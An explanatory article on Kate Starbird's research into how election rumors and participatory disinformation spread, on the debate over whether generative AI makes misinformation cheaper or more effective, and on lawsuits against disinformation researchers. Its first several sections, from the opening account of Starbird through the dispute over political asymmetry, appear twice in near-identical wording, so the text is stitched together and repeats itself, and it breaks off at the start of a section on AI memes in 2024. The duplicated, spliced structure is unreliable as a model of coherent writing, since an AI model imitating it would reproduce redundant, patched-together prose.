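# Kate Starbird on generative AI and the spread of misinformation

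## How Starbird says rumors spread online

Kate Starbird is a professor at the University of Washington who studies how rumors and disinformation spread online, especially during disasters and elections. She trained in crisis informatics, the study of how people use digital technology in emergencies, and wrote her dissertation on volunteers who used Twitter to help after disasters. Rumors became her main research focus around 2013, she recalled in *Crowdsourcing Reality*, a 2026 episode of the podcast News Over Noise. She co-founded the university's Center for an Informed Public, which opened in 2019, and is a former director.

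Since 2023 Starbird has also commented, mostly briefly, on generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Her comments are based on an account of rumors that she and her colleagues developed over nearly fifteen years, largely from Twitter data and largely before such software was widely used.

### Rumors, evidence and frames

In the public lecture *A Spotlight on Rumors*, Starbird (2025) defined a rumor as an unofficial story that spreads through informal channels and contains uncertain or contested information. It may turn out to be true, false or something in between. Misinformation is false information, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone seeds or spreads on purpose for political, financial or reputational gain. It often has a true or plausible core and tends to involve a campaign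 of many messages. Many of the people who pass it on believe it.

Starbird's team prefers the word "rumor" for most of what it studies, partly because the word leaves open whether a claim is true. *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) argues that authorities lose public trust if they label a claim misinformation and it later proves valid, or even possible. Its example is the theory that COVID-19 began in a laboratory leak.

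People start rumors when something important has happened and nobody yet knows exactly what. They pool what they have seen and heard and propose explanations, a process Starbird calls collective sensemaking. The first case her team studied was the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, for which it collected about ten million tweets. Thousands of people online had tried to identify the bombers and settled on innocent men, including a missing college student. The team had expected to find a "self-correcting crowd", but over several crises it found that rumors usually spread faster than verified facts.

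Starbird's explanation of why sincere people get things wrong starts from the data-frame theory of the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues. In this theory, people make sense of events by joining evidence, which is whatever they see, read or hear, to a frame, which is a mental structure or expectation that gives the evidence meaning. Either can come first, since evidence can suggest a frame and a frame can determine which evidence people notice. *Misleading Ourselves* (Prochaska, Vera and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper that Starbird co-wrote, adds that people in the middle of an event settle for a plausible explanation because they can rarely check whether an explanation is accurate.

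A person can have good evidence and still reach a false conclusion. In November 2022, vote-counting machines in Maricopa County, Arizona, rejected some ballots, and poll workers told voters to drop them in a box to be counted elsewhere. This was part of the normal procedure, but voters who already expected fraud took it for fraud.

In *What is going on?*, Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron studied how individual tweets framed evidence about the election. They sampled 479 of 1.8 million tweets about the Arizona vote on 8 and 9 November 2022, and trained coders recorded what evidence each tweet offered and how its author interpreted, or framed, it. Of the tweets about election administration, 94% contained a frame, but only about 39% stated it outright. When a widely quoted tweet offered evidence without an explicit frame, commenters routinely supplied one, always that the election was badly run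 or crooked. About 17% of comments escalated the original frame, for instance from mismanagement to fraud, while 27% countered it. The sample is small and deliberately heavy on much-quoted posts, so these percentages describe one episode. Much of the evidence was accurate, but people misinterpreted it.

Prochaska and colleagues coded about 1,000 tweets on ten rumors from the 2020 and 2022 elections and found that people moved between the frames of voter fraud, media censorship and comparisons with "third world elections". In 2022 some people alleged disenfranchisement instead of fraud but kept the same villains. The researchers see a "deep story" behind these frames, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for a broad story that feels true to people's experience whether or not anyone can confirm it. Whoever shapes the deep story does not need to win the argument over each event, because people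 will fit future events into it.

The center's researchers work from this assumption. 1619 Education's *The Rumor Clinic* describes about a dozen of them meeting for the presidential debate of 10 September 2024 to look for the frames that would shape the next day's rumors. Starbird has also drawn a remedy from it, which the blog post *frames for collective sensemaking* quotes as "not better facts, but better frames". This is a bigger inference, because the studies above are observational and none of them tests whether offering people a better frame changes what they believe.

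### SharpieGate

The team's fullest example is SharpieGate, the false story that election workers in the 2020 presidential race had handed out felt-tip Sharpie pens to spoil the ballots of Donald Trump's supporters.

Trump, then president, first set the frame by tweeting in June 2020 that the election would be rigged and that foreign countries would print ballots. He and his allies repeated the theme for months. His campaign also asked supporters to report voting problems through initiatives such as "Army for Trump". Starbird told Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Release Comprehensive Twitter Dataset of False Claims About The 2020 Election*, that the campaign had given people a way to take part.

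On Election Day, some voters saw ink bleed through their ballots. At 7:17 a.m., an Arizona voter with about 3,000 followers tweeted a photograph and complained that the poll workers had shrugged. The post got 19 retweets. Minutes later, another small account advised voters to bring their own pens, and that post spread somewhat further. Maricopa County officials responded the same day that the ballots were designed for Sharpies and that bleed-through would not affect the count, but hardly anyone shared the correction.

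Shortly before nine that night, a right-wing activist posted a Facebook video in which a woman claimed that officials were invalidating people's votes by forcing them to use the pens. At 10:20 Fox News called Arizona for Joe Biden. Trump's supporters now had a loss to explain, and posts about Sharpies turned from worry to accusation.

An Arizona Twitter user with few followers wrote that voters had intentionally been given pens that would cancel their ballots. Charlie Kirk, founder of the conservative group Turning Point USA, retweeted her post, which eventually received 8,941 retweets. The user seems to have been sincere. Hours later, she read a correction on a local news site and deleted her tweets. Starbird calls what Kirk did "spotlighting," in which an account with a large following brings a small account's post to a mass audience. Influencers often did this by phrasing the claim as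 a question, which spared them responsibility if it was false.

The next morning the conservative operative Matt Schlapp tweeted that the pens were apparently invalidating ballots in Republican precincts, and Trump's two adult sons helped spread the story. Users posted more than 80,000 tweets about it in an hour and a half, more than on the entire previous day. National news outlets then published fact-checks, and the volume fell. On 5 November the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo posted a list of four supposed irregularities that included the pens. Eric Trump quoted her post, made the charge of fraud explicit and called on the FBI to act, which brought the story back to the circle that had set the frame.

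Starbird's team draws this kind of history as a spotlight graph, which plots the cumulative number of posts about a rumor over time. The curve is steep where the rumor is spreading fast. Circles on the curve mark individual posts, with larger circles for accounts that had more followers. In the SharpieGate graph, the curve starts low, with circles so small they are hard to see. The large circles appear later, and the curve rises steeply around them.

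Such a graph shows who posted before whom and how large each post's potential audience was. It is harder to tell from the graph what caused a rumor to spread, because an influencer may join a rumor that is already growing, and a follower count is only an upper limit on how many followers saw a post directly. The data are also incomplete. Twitter's feed dropped roughly 30% of the SharpieGate tweets on Election Day, although the team could recover the widely shared ones from their retweets. And because the team chose cases that had spread, those cases don't show how often a ready frame and a willing influencer fail to produce a widespread rumor.

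### Participants and performers

Starbird uses the term "participatory disinformation" for the general pattern in which political elites, influencers and ordinary people jointly make and spread disinformation that many of them believe. Starbird, Arif and Wilson set out an early version of this idea in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* in 2019. Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of the Big Lie* notes that Michael Trice, a lecturer at MIT, also used the term for GamerGate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry.

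The people who spread false fraud claims in the 2020 election were mostly Americans, many of them posting from verified accounts. Elites set an expectation of fraud, crowds supplied many of the stories that fit it, influencers passed those stories on to the elites, and the elites repeated them to the crowds. Many researchers, including Starbird, had previously seen disinformation as manipulation from above, because Russian operatives had used fake accounts to manipulate Americans during the 2016 election.

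In *How MAGA Media Is Like Improv Theater* (2024), Starbird and Danielle Lee Tomson, the center's research manager, compare this arrangement on the American right to improvised theater. The influencers are the performers. They share a goal and some loose conventions, such as "just asking questions", featuring one another and offering a photo or a statistic as proof, but they have no full script. An improv scene grows around a novel idea called a "game". Right-wing influencers look for theirs in online forums and their own audiences, then raise the stakes. They learn from likes and comments within minutes which lines work. An audience member with a good enough story may get a moment on stage, as happened with the Arizona voters and, in 2024, with the false rumor that immigrants in Ohio were eating pets.

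Influence therefore runs in both directions. On News Over Noise, Starbird said that audiences can radicalize their influencers by rewarding ever more extreme material, a pattern she credited to Ong and Cabañes' research in the Philippines. She also said that the left has similar but less developed networks. This account is a metaphor, though several studies support it, and Tomson and Starbird do not try to measure how much audiences steer anyone.

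### The dispute over political asymmetry

Starbird said in the 2025 lecture that everyone is vulnerable to rumors, but that Republicans and Trump supporters spread far more of the false claims about the 2020 election. Citing other researchers, she said the imbalance extends to other topics and countries and is associated with right-wing populism rather than traditional conservatism.

The evidence for the United States comes largely from two collections of tweets that Starbird's team helped build. Kennedy, Wack and colleagues (2022), in *Repeat Spreaders and Election Delegitimization*, gathered tweets on 456 misleading stories about the 2020 election, 307 of which cast doubt on its legitimacy. The set holds over 49 million tweets and skews heavily toward pro-Trump accounts, Hendrix reported. But Biden supporters were the main spreaders of allegations about the Postal Service, one of the five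 largest groups of stories. Qiu (2020), in *Trump allies are among the frequent purveyors of election misinformation*, cited a pre-election analysis in which just 20 accounts, including Trump's, made up a fifth of all shares of voting misinformation.

Schafer, Duskin and colleagues (2024) collected 1.81 million tweets about 135 rumors from the 2022 midterms for *ElectionRumors2022*. They inferred each account's politics from its retweets. First they identified prominent accounts with shared audiences, which fell into a left-leaning and a right-leaning cluster. Then they assigned any other account to a side if more than 80% of its retweets of prominent accounts were of accounts on that side. They counted a rumor as partisan if one side wrote more than half of the tweets about it.

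| Leaning | Posts | Rumors | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 81% | 61% |
| Left | 18% | 16% | 29% |
| Undetermined | 3% | 3% | 9% |

The data included more right-leaning accounts than left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning accounts also posted more each. Rumors about Arizona, where the machines failed, explain part of the gap, but even without them the right posted more than twice as much as the left.

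The result could reflect researcher bias, because the team decided what to count. It chose search terms such as "fraud" and "tabulator" based on its experience of 2020, so it may have been better at finding the kinds of rumor it had seen before. It kept only claims that authoritative sources contradicted or could not substantiate, so a person who distrusts those sources will distrust the sorting too. I would be surprised if such choices alone produced a ratio of more than four to one, but I am more confident in the direction of the result than in its size. The result also covers only English-language rumors about election procedure on one platform.

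## How Starbird says rumors spread online

Kate Starbird is a professor at the University of Washington who studies how rumors and disinformation spread online, especially during disasters and elections. She trained in crisis informatics, the study of how people use digital technology in emergencies, and wrote her dissertation on volunteers who used Twitter to help after disasters. Rumors became the main focus of her research from about 2013, she recalled in 2026 on *Crowdsourcing Reality*, an episode of the podcast News Over Noise. She co-founded the university's Center for an Informed Public, which opened in 2019, and is a former director of the center.

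Since 2023 Starbird has also commented, mostly briefly, on generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Her comments are based on an account of rumors that she and her colleagues developed over nearly fifteen years, largely from Twitter data and largely before such software was widely used.

### Rumors, evidence and frames

In the public lecture *A Spotlight on Rumors*, Starbird (2025) defined a rumor as an unofficial story that travels through informal channels and contains uncertain or contested information. It may turn out to be true, false or something in between. Misinformation is false information, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone seeds or spreads on purpose, for political, financial or reputational gain. It often has a true or plausible core and tends to work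 as a campaign of many messages, and many people who pass it on believe it.

Starbird's team prefers the word "rumor" for most of what it studies, partly because the word leaves open whether a claim is true. *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) argues that authorities who label a claim misinformation lose public trust if the claim later proves valid, or even possible, and gives the theory that COVID-19 began in a laboratory leak as an example.

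People start rumors when something important has happened and the facts are still unclear. They pool what they have seen and heard and propose explanations, a process Starbird calls collective sensemaking. For its first rumor study, her team collected about ten million tweets about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. People online had tried to identify the bombers and accused innocent people, including a missing college student. The team began this line of research expecting to find a "self-correcting crowd", but over several crises it found that rumors usually spread faster than verified facts.

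Starbird uses the data-frame theory of the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues to explain how sincere people get things wrong. In this theory, sensemaking combines evidence (whatever people see, read or hear) with a frame, a mental structure or expectation that connects the evidence and gives it meaning. People can form a frame from the evidence, or start with a frame that determines which evidence they notice. *Misleading Ourselves* (Prochaska, Vera and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper that Starbird co-wrote, adds that people in the middle of an event settle for a plausible explanation because they can rarely check whether it is accurate.

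A person can hold good evidence and still reach a false conclusion. In November 2022, vote-counting machines in Maricopa County, Arizona, rejected some ballots, and poll workers told voters to drop them in a box for counting elsewhere. The box was part of the normal procedure, but many people who already expected fraud took these events for fraud. Pistorius (2026) reports in *From online rumors to participatory disinformation* that Starbird was still making this point in a 2026 keynote, where she said that both bad facts and "faulty frames" mislead people.

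For *What is going on?*, Starbird, Prochaska and Yamron sampled 479 tweets from 1.8 million about the Arizona vote on 8 and 9 November 2022. Trained coders recorded the evidence each tweet offered and its frame, meaning how the author interpreted that evidence. Of the tweets about election administration, 94% contained a frame, but only about 39% stated it explicitly. When a widely quoted tweet had no explicit frame, commenters routinely supplied one, and it was always that the election lacked integrity. About 17% of comments escalated the original frame, for instance from a mess to a fraud, while 27% countered it. The sample is small and deliberately favors much-quoted posts, so these percentages describe one episode. They still help show that people went wrong in interpreting the evidence, much of which was accurate.

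Prochaska and colleagues coded about 1,000 tweets on ten rumors from the 2020 and 2022 elections and found that people moved between the frames of voter fraud, media censorship and comparisons with "third world elections". In 2022 some replaced claims of fraud with claims of disenfranchisement but kept the same villains. The researchers see a "deep story" behind these shifting frames, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for a broad story that feels true to people's experience whether or not anyone can confirm it. Whoever shapes the deep story does not need to win the argument over each event, because people will fit future events into it.

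The center's researchers work from this assumption. 1619 Education's *The Rumor Clinic* recounts how about a dozen of them met for the presidential debate of 10 September 2024 to look for the frames that would shape the next day's rumors. Starbird has also drawn a remedy from the assumption, which appears in the blog post *frames for collective sensemaking* as "not better facts, but better frames". This remedy goes beyond the studies above, which are observational and don't test whether offering people a better frame changes what they believe.

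### SharpieGate

The team's fullest example is SharpieGate, the false story that election workers in the 2020 presidential election handed out felt-tip Sharpie pens to spoil the ballots of Donald Trump's supporters.

The frame came first, in June 2020, when Trump, then president, tweeted that the election would be rigged and that foreign countries would print ballots. He and his allies repeated the theme for months. His campaign also asked supporters to report voting problems, through initiatives such as "Army for Trump". Starbird told Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Release Comprehensive Twitter Dataset of False Claims About The 2020 Election*, that this gave people a way to take part.

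On Election Day, some voters noticed ink bleeding through their ballots. At 7:17 a.m., an Arizona voter with about 3,000 followers tweeted a photograph and complained that poll workers were unconcerned. The post got 19 retweets. Minutes later, another small account advised voters to bring their own pens, and that post spread somewhat more widely. Maricopa County officials said the same day that the ballots were designed for Sharpies and that bleed-through would not affect the count, but hardly anyone shared the correction.

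Shortly before nine that night, a right-wing activist posted a Facebook video in which a woman claimed that officials were invalidating people's votes by forcing them to use Sharpies. At 10:20 Fox News called Arizona for Joe Biden. Trump's supporters now had a loss to explain, and posts about the pens turned from worry to accusation.

One of them came from an Arizona user with few followers, who wrote that the pens were a deliberate way of canceling votes. Charlie Kirk, founder of the conservative group Turning Point USA, retweeted the post, which got 8,941 retweets in total. The user seems to have been sincere, and deleted the tweets hours later after reading a correction on a local news site. Starbird calls what Kirk did spotlighting, in which an account with a large following amplifies a small account's post to a mass audience. Influencers sometimes phrased such posts as questions, which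 spared them responsibility if the claim was false.

The next morning the conservative operative Matt Schlapp tweeted that the pens were apparently invalidating ballots in Republican precincts, and Trump's two adult sons helped spread the story. In an hour and a half users posted more than 80,000 tweets about it, more than in the previous 24 hours. National news outlets then published fact-checks, and the number of tweets fell. On 5 November the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo posted a list of four supposed irregularities that included the pens. Eric Trump, part of the circle that had originally set the frame, quoted her post, made the charge of fraud explicit and called on the FBI to act.

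Starbird's team draws this kind of history as a spotlight graph, which plots the cumulative number of posts about the rumor over time. The curve is steep where the rumor is spreading fast. Circles on the curve mark individual posts, and their size reflects the account's follower count. In the SharpieGate graph, the curve starts low, with circles so small that they are hard to see. Large circles appear later, and the curve rises sharply around them.

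Such a graph shows who posted before whom and how large each potential audience was. Cause is harder to determine, because an influencer may join a rumor that is already spreading, and a follower count gives only the number of people who might have seen a post. The team also lost roughly 30% of the SharpieGate tweets on Election Day because of limits on Twitter's data feed, although it could recover the widely shared ones from their retweets. And because the team chose cases that had spread, they don't show how often rumors fail to spread despite a ready frame and a willing influencer.

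### Participants and performers

Starbird calls the general pattern "participatory disinformation", in which political elites, influencers and ordinary people make and spread disinformation together, and many of them believe it. Starbird, Arif and Wilson set out an early version of this idea in 2019 in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work*. According to Tech Policy Press' *Anatomy of the Big Lie*, Michael Trice, a lecturer at MIT, used a similar phrase in writing about GamerGate, a harassment campaign against women in the video game industry.

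The idea corrected a top-down view of disinformation that many researchers, including Starbird, had taken from the 2016 election, when Russian operatives used fake accounts to manipulate Americans. In 2020, the people who spread false fraud claims were mostly Americans, many of them posting from verified accounts, and much of the material came from ordinary users. Elites set an expectation of fraud, crowds supplied stories to fit it, influencers passed the stories up to the elites, and the elites repeated them to the crowds.

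In *How MAGA Media Is Like Improv Theater* (2024), Starbird and Danielle Lee Tomson, the center's research manager, compare this arrangement on the American right to improvised theater. The influencers are the performers. They have no tight script, but they share a goal and some loose conventions, such as "just asking questions", engaging with one another's posts and producing a photo or a statistic as proof. An improv scene grows around a novel idea called a "game". Right-wing influencers look for theirs in online forums and in their own audiences, then raise the stakes. They learn at once from likes and comments which lines work. An audience member with a good enough story may get a moment on stage, as happened with the Arizona voters and again in 2024 with the false rumor that immigrants in Ohio were eating pets.

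Audiences and influencers therefore influence each other. On News Over Noise, Starbird said that audiences can radicalize their influencers by rewarding increasingly problematic material, an observation she credited to Ong and Cabañes' research in the Philippines. She also said that the left has similar but less developed networks. This account is a metaphor, though several studies support it, and Tomson and Starbird do not try to measure how far audiences steer anyone.

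### The dispute over political asymmetry

Starbird said in the 2025 lecture that everyone is vulnerable to rumors, but that Republicans and Trump supporters spread far more of the false claims about the 2020 election. Citing other researchers, she said the imbalance extends to other topics and countries and is associated with right-wing populism, not traditional conservatism.

For American elections, much of the evidence comes from two collections of tweets that Starbird's team helped to build. Kennedy, Wack and colleagues (2022), in *Repeat Spreaders and Election Delegitimization*, gathered tweets on 456 misinformation stories about the 2020 election, 307 of which cast doubt on its legitimacy. The set holds over 49 million tweets and skews heavily toward pro-Trump accounts, Hendrix reported. Biden supporters, however, were the main spreaders of allegations about the Postal Service, one of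 the five largest groups of stories. Qiu (2020), in *Trump allies are among the frequent purveyors of election misinformation*, cited a pre-election analysis in which posts from just 20 accounts, including Trump's, accounted for a fifth of all shares of voting misinformation.

Schafer, Duskin and colleagues (2024) assembled *ElectionRumors2022*, a dataset of 1.81 million tweets on 135 rumors about the 2022 midterms. They inferred each account's politics from its retweets. First they identified prominent accounts with shared audiences, which fell into a left-leaning and a right-leaning cluster. Then they assigned any other account to a side if more than 80% of its retweets of prominent accounts were of accounts on that side. They counted a rumor as partisan if one side wrote more than half of the tweets about it.

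| Leaning | Posts | Rumors | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 81% | 61% |
| Left | 18% | 16% | 29% |
| Undetermined | 3% | 3% | 9% |

The data included more right-leaning accounts than left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning accounts also posted more on average. The machine failures in Arizona explain part of the gap. Even without the Arizona rumors, the right posted more than twice as much as the left.

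Researcher bias could have affected this result, because the team decided what to count. It drew on its experience of 2020 to choose search terms such as "fraud" and "tabulator", which could have made it better at finding the kinds of rumor it had seen before. It kept only claims that authoritative sources contradicted or did not substantiate, so people who distrust those sources will also distrust the selection. These choices probably could not produce a ratio of more than four to one on their own, but they make the size of the ratio less certain than its direction. The finding also covers only rumors about election procedures and results, mostly in English, on one platform.

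Starbird's critics have accused researchers like her of censorship, and a congressional committee has questioned her. In the lecture, she replied that some powerful people gained their positions by exploiting online attention and do not want the public to understand how they did it. She called their criticism strategic and in bad faith. That reply addresses her critics' motives but does not defend her methods. The published data are a better defense, because Schafer and colleagues released the identifiers of the tweets so that others could check the work, although Twitter has since made the posts much harder to retrieve. Starbird also openly takes a side. She ended the lecture with a call to "rage against the bullshit machine", using "bullshit" to mean persuasion that ignores whether it is true. Opponents can quote that as a sign of partisanship, but it does not change the counts in the published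 data.

### What a false rumor needs

According to Starbird, a false claim spreads when people already hold a frame that gives it meaning, enough of them are willing to add to it and repeat it, and someone with a large audience amplifies it. None of this requires a convincing fake. The Arizona rumors drew on real events, since the ink did bleed through and, two years later, the machines did reject ballots. Fakes also circulate, but they have not needed to be good or new. Starbird noted that the same fake picture of a shark swimming along a flooded freeway came back in every major hurricane from Sandy in 2012 to Harvey in 2017. The Harvey tweet drew hundreds of thousands of engagements.

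## Warnings in 2023 about cheap, tailored content

Starbird's main comment on generative AI before the 2024 election year was about cost. In WIRED's *This Disinformation Is Just for You* (1 August 2023), she said that people could use AI to customize manipulative online content cheaply, according to the summary in UW iSchool's *In UW public lecture, Jevin West discusses power and pitfalls* (2023). West, who co-founded the Center for an Informed Public with Starbird, cited her comments in a lecture that October and added that people could now target videos more precisely than before, "incredibly cheaply and at scale".

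### What tailoring used to cost

Starbird's team had come across hand-tailored content more or less by accident. In 2016 her students were studying how Twitter users framed police shootings of Black Americans. They mapped who retweeted whom and found two separate communities, one supporting Black Lives Matter and one opposing it. They published the study in October 2017. A few weeks later Twitter released a list of accounts belonging to the Internet Research Agency, an organization in St. Petersburg, Russia, that ran disinformation operations against Americans. In the 2025 lecture, Starbird recalled recognizing some of the names from her own paper's tables of the most retweeted accounts. The Russian accounts were active in both communities and behaved differently in each. Twitter's chief executive had retweeted one of them, and several others had worked their way into conservative grassroots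 organizing.

An operation like this needs people who know what each audience cares about and can write as its members do. They have to keep every false persona consistent and post often enough to hold attention. Each new audience adds to this work, and a foreign operation also needs staff who know the language and culture.

A language model, software that generates text, removes most of the work of writing and translating. An Associated Press story that Fortune carried in December 2023 gave examples that worried experts, such as false voting announcements in several languages on WhatsApp and imitations of local government websites. AI may also supply some of the cultural knowledge. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, were skeptical of most fears about AI and disinformation but allowed that it might improve the "cultural fluency"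 of people trying to influence other countries. This help is less certain than the help with writing, because an operator who doesn't know a community will struggle to tell whether the model's text sounds right.

The model does not supply social media accounts that people already follow, or a way to put each version in front of the people it was written for. Domestic movements may not need much help with tailoring. In participatory disinformation, as Starbird describes it, ordinary members supply many of the stories, and they already know their community's language and grievances. If she is right, easier tailoring should help outsiders more than insiders, though this is an inference from her research that she is not known to have drawn herself.

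### Quantity, quality and personalization

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier called the fears about generative AI overblown. They argued against the fears that AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalization of misinformation. They listed the WIRED article among the sources of the fear about personalization.

On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were already plentiful and free, many went unnoticed, and more supply does not give anyone more time to read. The average internet user sees very few of these stories, while a small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions, consumes most of them. These users can already find what they want, partly because they care less about the particular story than about the broad narrative it supports. This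 point about narratives is close to Starbird's view of frames.

On quality, they pointed out that Photoshop had long allowed people to make convincing fakes. Some may have had good reasons not to, since a polished post can seem less authentic. AI might also improve reliable news by helping journalists. Because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase misinformation's appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news before misinformation made up a larger share of what people read. Suppose someone reads 50 reliable articles for each false one. If AI makes reliable news 2% more appealing, this person reads one more reliable article. The appeal of false articles would have to double for the person to read one more false article.

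This comparison uses totals, which can hide a problem. The Associated Press reported in December 2023 that 57% of Republicans did not believe Joe Biden had been legitimately elected, so a false belief had become common even though most people supposedly see little misinformation. Many of them had probably heard the claim from Trump or on cable news, which a count of false articles might miss. But this example does little to support the fears about AI, because Trump did not need AI to make the claim.

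On personalization, Simon and colleagues agreed that a model that can imitate many styles might plausibly write more persuasive messages. They gave several reasons to expect little from it:

- Generative AI does not directly improve the systems that deliver messages to selected people.
- The models of the time held no direct information about individual users.
- Studies of targeted political advertising had mostly found small effects that depended on context, partly because many people ignore the messages.

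The commentary mentioned that chatbots might one day befriend people in large numbers and then feed them misinformation, but set this aside as speculation. Its point about what models know about their users is the most likely to go out of date. The evidence that persuasion is difficult does not depend on the models of 2023. However, the commentary acknowledged that most of its evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

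Kapoor and Narayanan added that studies had not detected a meaningful effect of Russia's 2016 social media accounts on Americans' attitudes, polarization or votes. Some of the accounts Starbird's team found were carefully tailored and had large audiences, so the lack of a detected effect is a reason to doubt that cheaper tailoring alone would change many votes. It does not rule out other effects, such as making online arguments more hostile.

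### The distribution bottleneck

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argued that producing disinformation had never been the hard part. They wrote that getting it into people's feeds costs far more than making it, and that generative AI does not reduce that cost.

Kapoor and Narayanan gave the example of a 2023 hoax in which a Twitter account posted an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon. The image was crude, with fence bars that blurred into one another, and the local fire department soon debunked it. It still caused a brief panic and affected the stock market. They attributed this to the account's blue check mark, which made it look like a news organization, and to retweets from verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers. An old photograph of a bombing might have had the same effect.

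A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose that 1,000 posts from accounts nobody follows get ten views each, or 10,000 in total, from people who find them in searches or replies. Then an account with three million followers reposts one of them, and 5% of those followers, or 150,000 people, see it.

| Illustration | Posts | Average views per post | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
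| Accounts nobody follows | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| One repost by an account with 3 million followers | 1 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Accounts nobody follows, but an algorithm shows one post in 1,000 to 200,000 people | 1,000 | about 210 | about 210,000 |

The single repost gets 15 times as many views as the thousand posts combined. Someone without an influential ally would need 15,000 posts to get as many views. AI can write those cheaply, but the platform would also have to take no action against the accounts.

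The argument is weaker in the third row. The first two rows assume that a post's reach depends on who shares it, but Kapoor and Narayanan themselves noted that on platforms like TikTok, where an algorithm chooses what people see, the content matters, not its creator. If the algorithm gives each post a one in 1,000 chance of a large audience, the thousand posts get more views on average than the influencer's repost, though there is about a 37% chance that none of them gets a large audience. Volume has some value on such a platform because each extra post is another chance.

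The security researcher Bruce Schneier doubted that distribution would stay difficult. In *Political Disinformation and AI*, he noted that developers were connecting generative AI to tools that would make distribution easier too. He also described what the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calls persona bots, AI-run accounts that post about an invented everyday life, join interest groups and only occasionally say something political. One such account has negligible influence, but thousands or millions might have a lot. Schneier presented this as a hypothetical scenario. The accounts would also need time to build relationships before they were useful.

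Much of Starbird's research fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that reach limits disinformation more than volume does. SharpieGate, for example, spread with the help of influencers who drew attention to posts from small accounts. But Starbird is not known to have made this argument herself.

Starbird's closest statements from 2023 come from a keynote at a Stanford conference that September. Rosenfeld (2023), in *Election Defenders' Top 2024 Worry*, quoted her as saying that misinformation sometimes involves false evidence or deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered recordings and images of things people never said or did. "More often", she said, it involves misrepresentations, misinterpretations and mischaracterizations. She also said that most of the content that spreads in a disinformation campaign comes from unwitting people or sincere believers. Neither statement compares the cost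 of reaching people with the cost of making content.

Her comment to WIRED is compatible with all this. AI can make tailored content much cheaper and still have little effect on what spreads, if something other than cost was limiting the content's reach.

### The December warning about platforms

Starbird's other prominent warning of 2023 was about social media platforms shrinking their content moderation teams. X (formerly Twitter), Meta and YouTube had laid off thousands of employees and contractors since 2020, including some content moderators. In the December story that Fortune carried, Starbird said the shrinking of such teams "sets the stage for things to be worse in 2024 than in 2020". She also expected Trump to keep using false claims of election fraud to motivate his supporters.

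The several warnings about AI in the same story come from people other than Starbird. The most dramatic is from Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at her university, who expected "a tsunami of misinformation" but said he could not prove it. Starbird's prediction was about a different cause.

Moderation can limit a false post's reach whether a person or a model wrote it. Kapoor and Narayanan expected many more deepfakes in the 2024 campaign, and wrote that if these reached voters, one major reason would be that platforms had rolled back their protections. The advocacy group Free Press counted 17 policies against hate and misinformation that X, Meta and YouTube had removed between them. YouTube, for example, had stopped removing false claims that fraud had marred the 2020 election. Elon Musk had also overhauled Twitter's verification system, the feature that had made the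 Pentagon hoax look credible.

Meta replied that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security and that no technology company did more to protect elections. Staff numbers do not measure how much false content gets through, at Meta or at the companies that made cuts, so Starbird's warning was a forecast.

### Pressure on the researchers

The people who tracked election rumors were also under pressure. In *A Battle for Better Information*, Starbird (2023) wrote that she had gone "from researcher to subject" that year. Her critics focused on the Election Integrity Partnership, a 2020 project in which researchers from several institutions tracked rumors about voting and sometimes reported posts to the platforms. Representative Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, led a congressional investigation into this kind of work, and Starbird had to give an interview she described as hostile. She and the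 center received more than 40 public records requests. She later said she lost almost a year of productivity working out how to respond. Some colleagues elsewhere chose to say nothing in public, which she thought was understandable but mistaken.

On 2 May 2023 America First Legal, a conservative group associated with the Trump adviser Stephen Miller, sued Starbird and other researchers and institutions. The plaintiffs were Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist who had campaigned against COVID-19 restrictions, and Jim Hoft, founder of the right-wing website The Gateway Pundit. They alleged that the researchers had conspired with the federal government to censor conservative speech about COVID-19 and elections, according to America First Legal's *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory, Atlantic Council*.

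Judge Terry Doughty dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. Renée DiResta, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory and one of Starbird's co-defendants, wrote in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court* (2026) that Hines's material appeared in only one of the project's case files, which an analyst had marked as outside its scope. Nineteen files contained Gateway Pundit material, and the researchers had sent some of these to platforms, but nothing connected them to Twitter's suspension of Hoft's account. The platforms took no action on about two-thirds of the project's reports. The judge also noted that Facebook had its own longstanding moderation policies (quoted in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*, 2026).

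Hines appealed, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 24 November 2026. The court found that Hines could not trace Facebook's actions to the defendants and therefore had no standing to sue (opinion quoted at length in DiResta, 2026, *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*). This was a ruling on jurisdiction, and the dismissal was without prejudice, so it did not finally decide the underlying claim. However, both courts looked at the evidence, and neither found any communication in which the project had reported Hines to Facebook.

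The ruling came too late to affect the work in 2024. Stanford had closed its observatory that June, which DiResta attributes to a combination of lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure. The Election Integrity Partnership did not operate during the 2024 election.

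## AI images and rumors in the 2024 US election

Starbird said little about AI during the 2024 campaign. Her main comment on its role came in the February 2025 lecture, where she described how Trump's supporters used AI to make memes about a false rumor that immigrants in Ohio were eating pets. The rumor was already spreading when they made the memes.

### The pets rumor

Starbird presented the pets rumor as participatory disinformation that developed much as SharpieGate had. The frame came before the rumor, as leading Republicans claimed throughout the campaign that noncitizens were voting and that immigrants were driving a crime wave.

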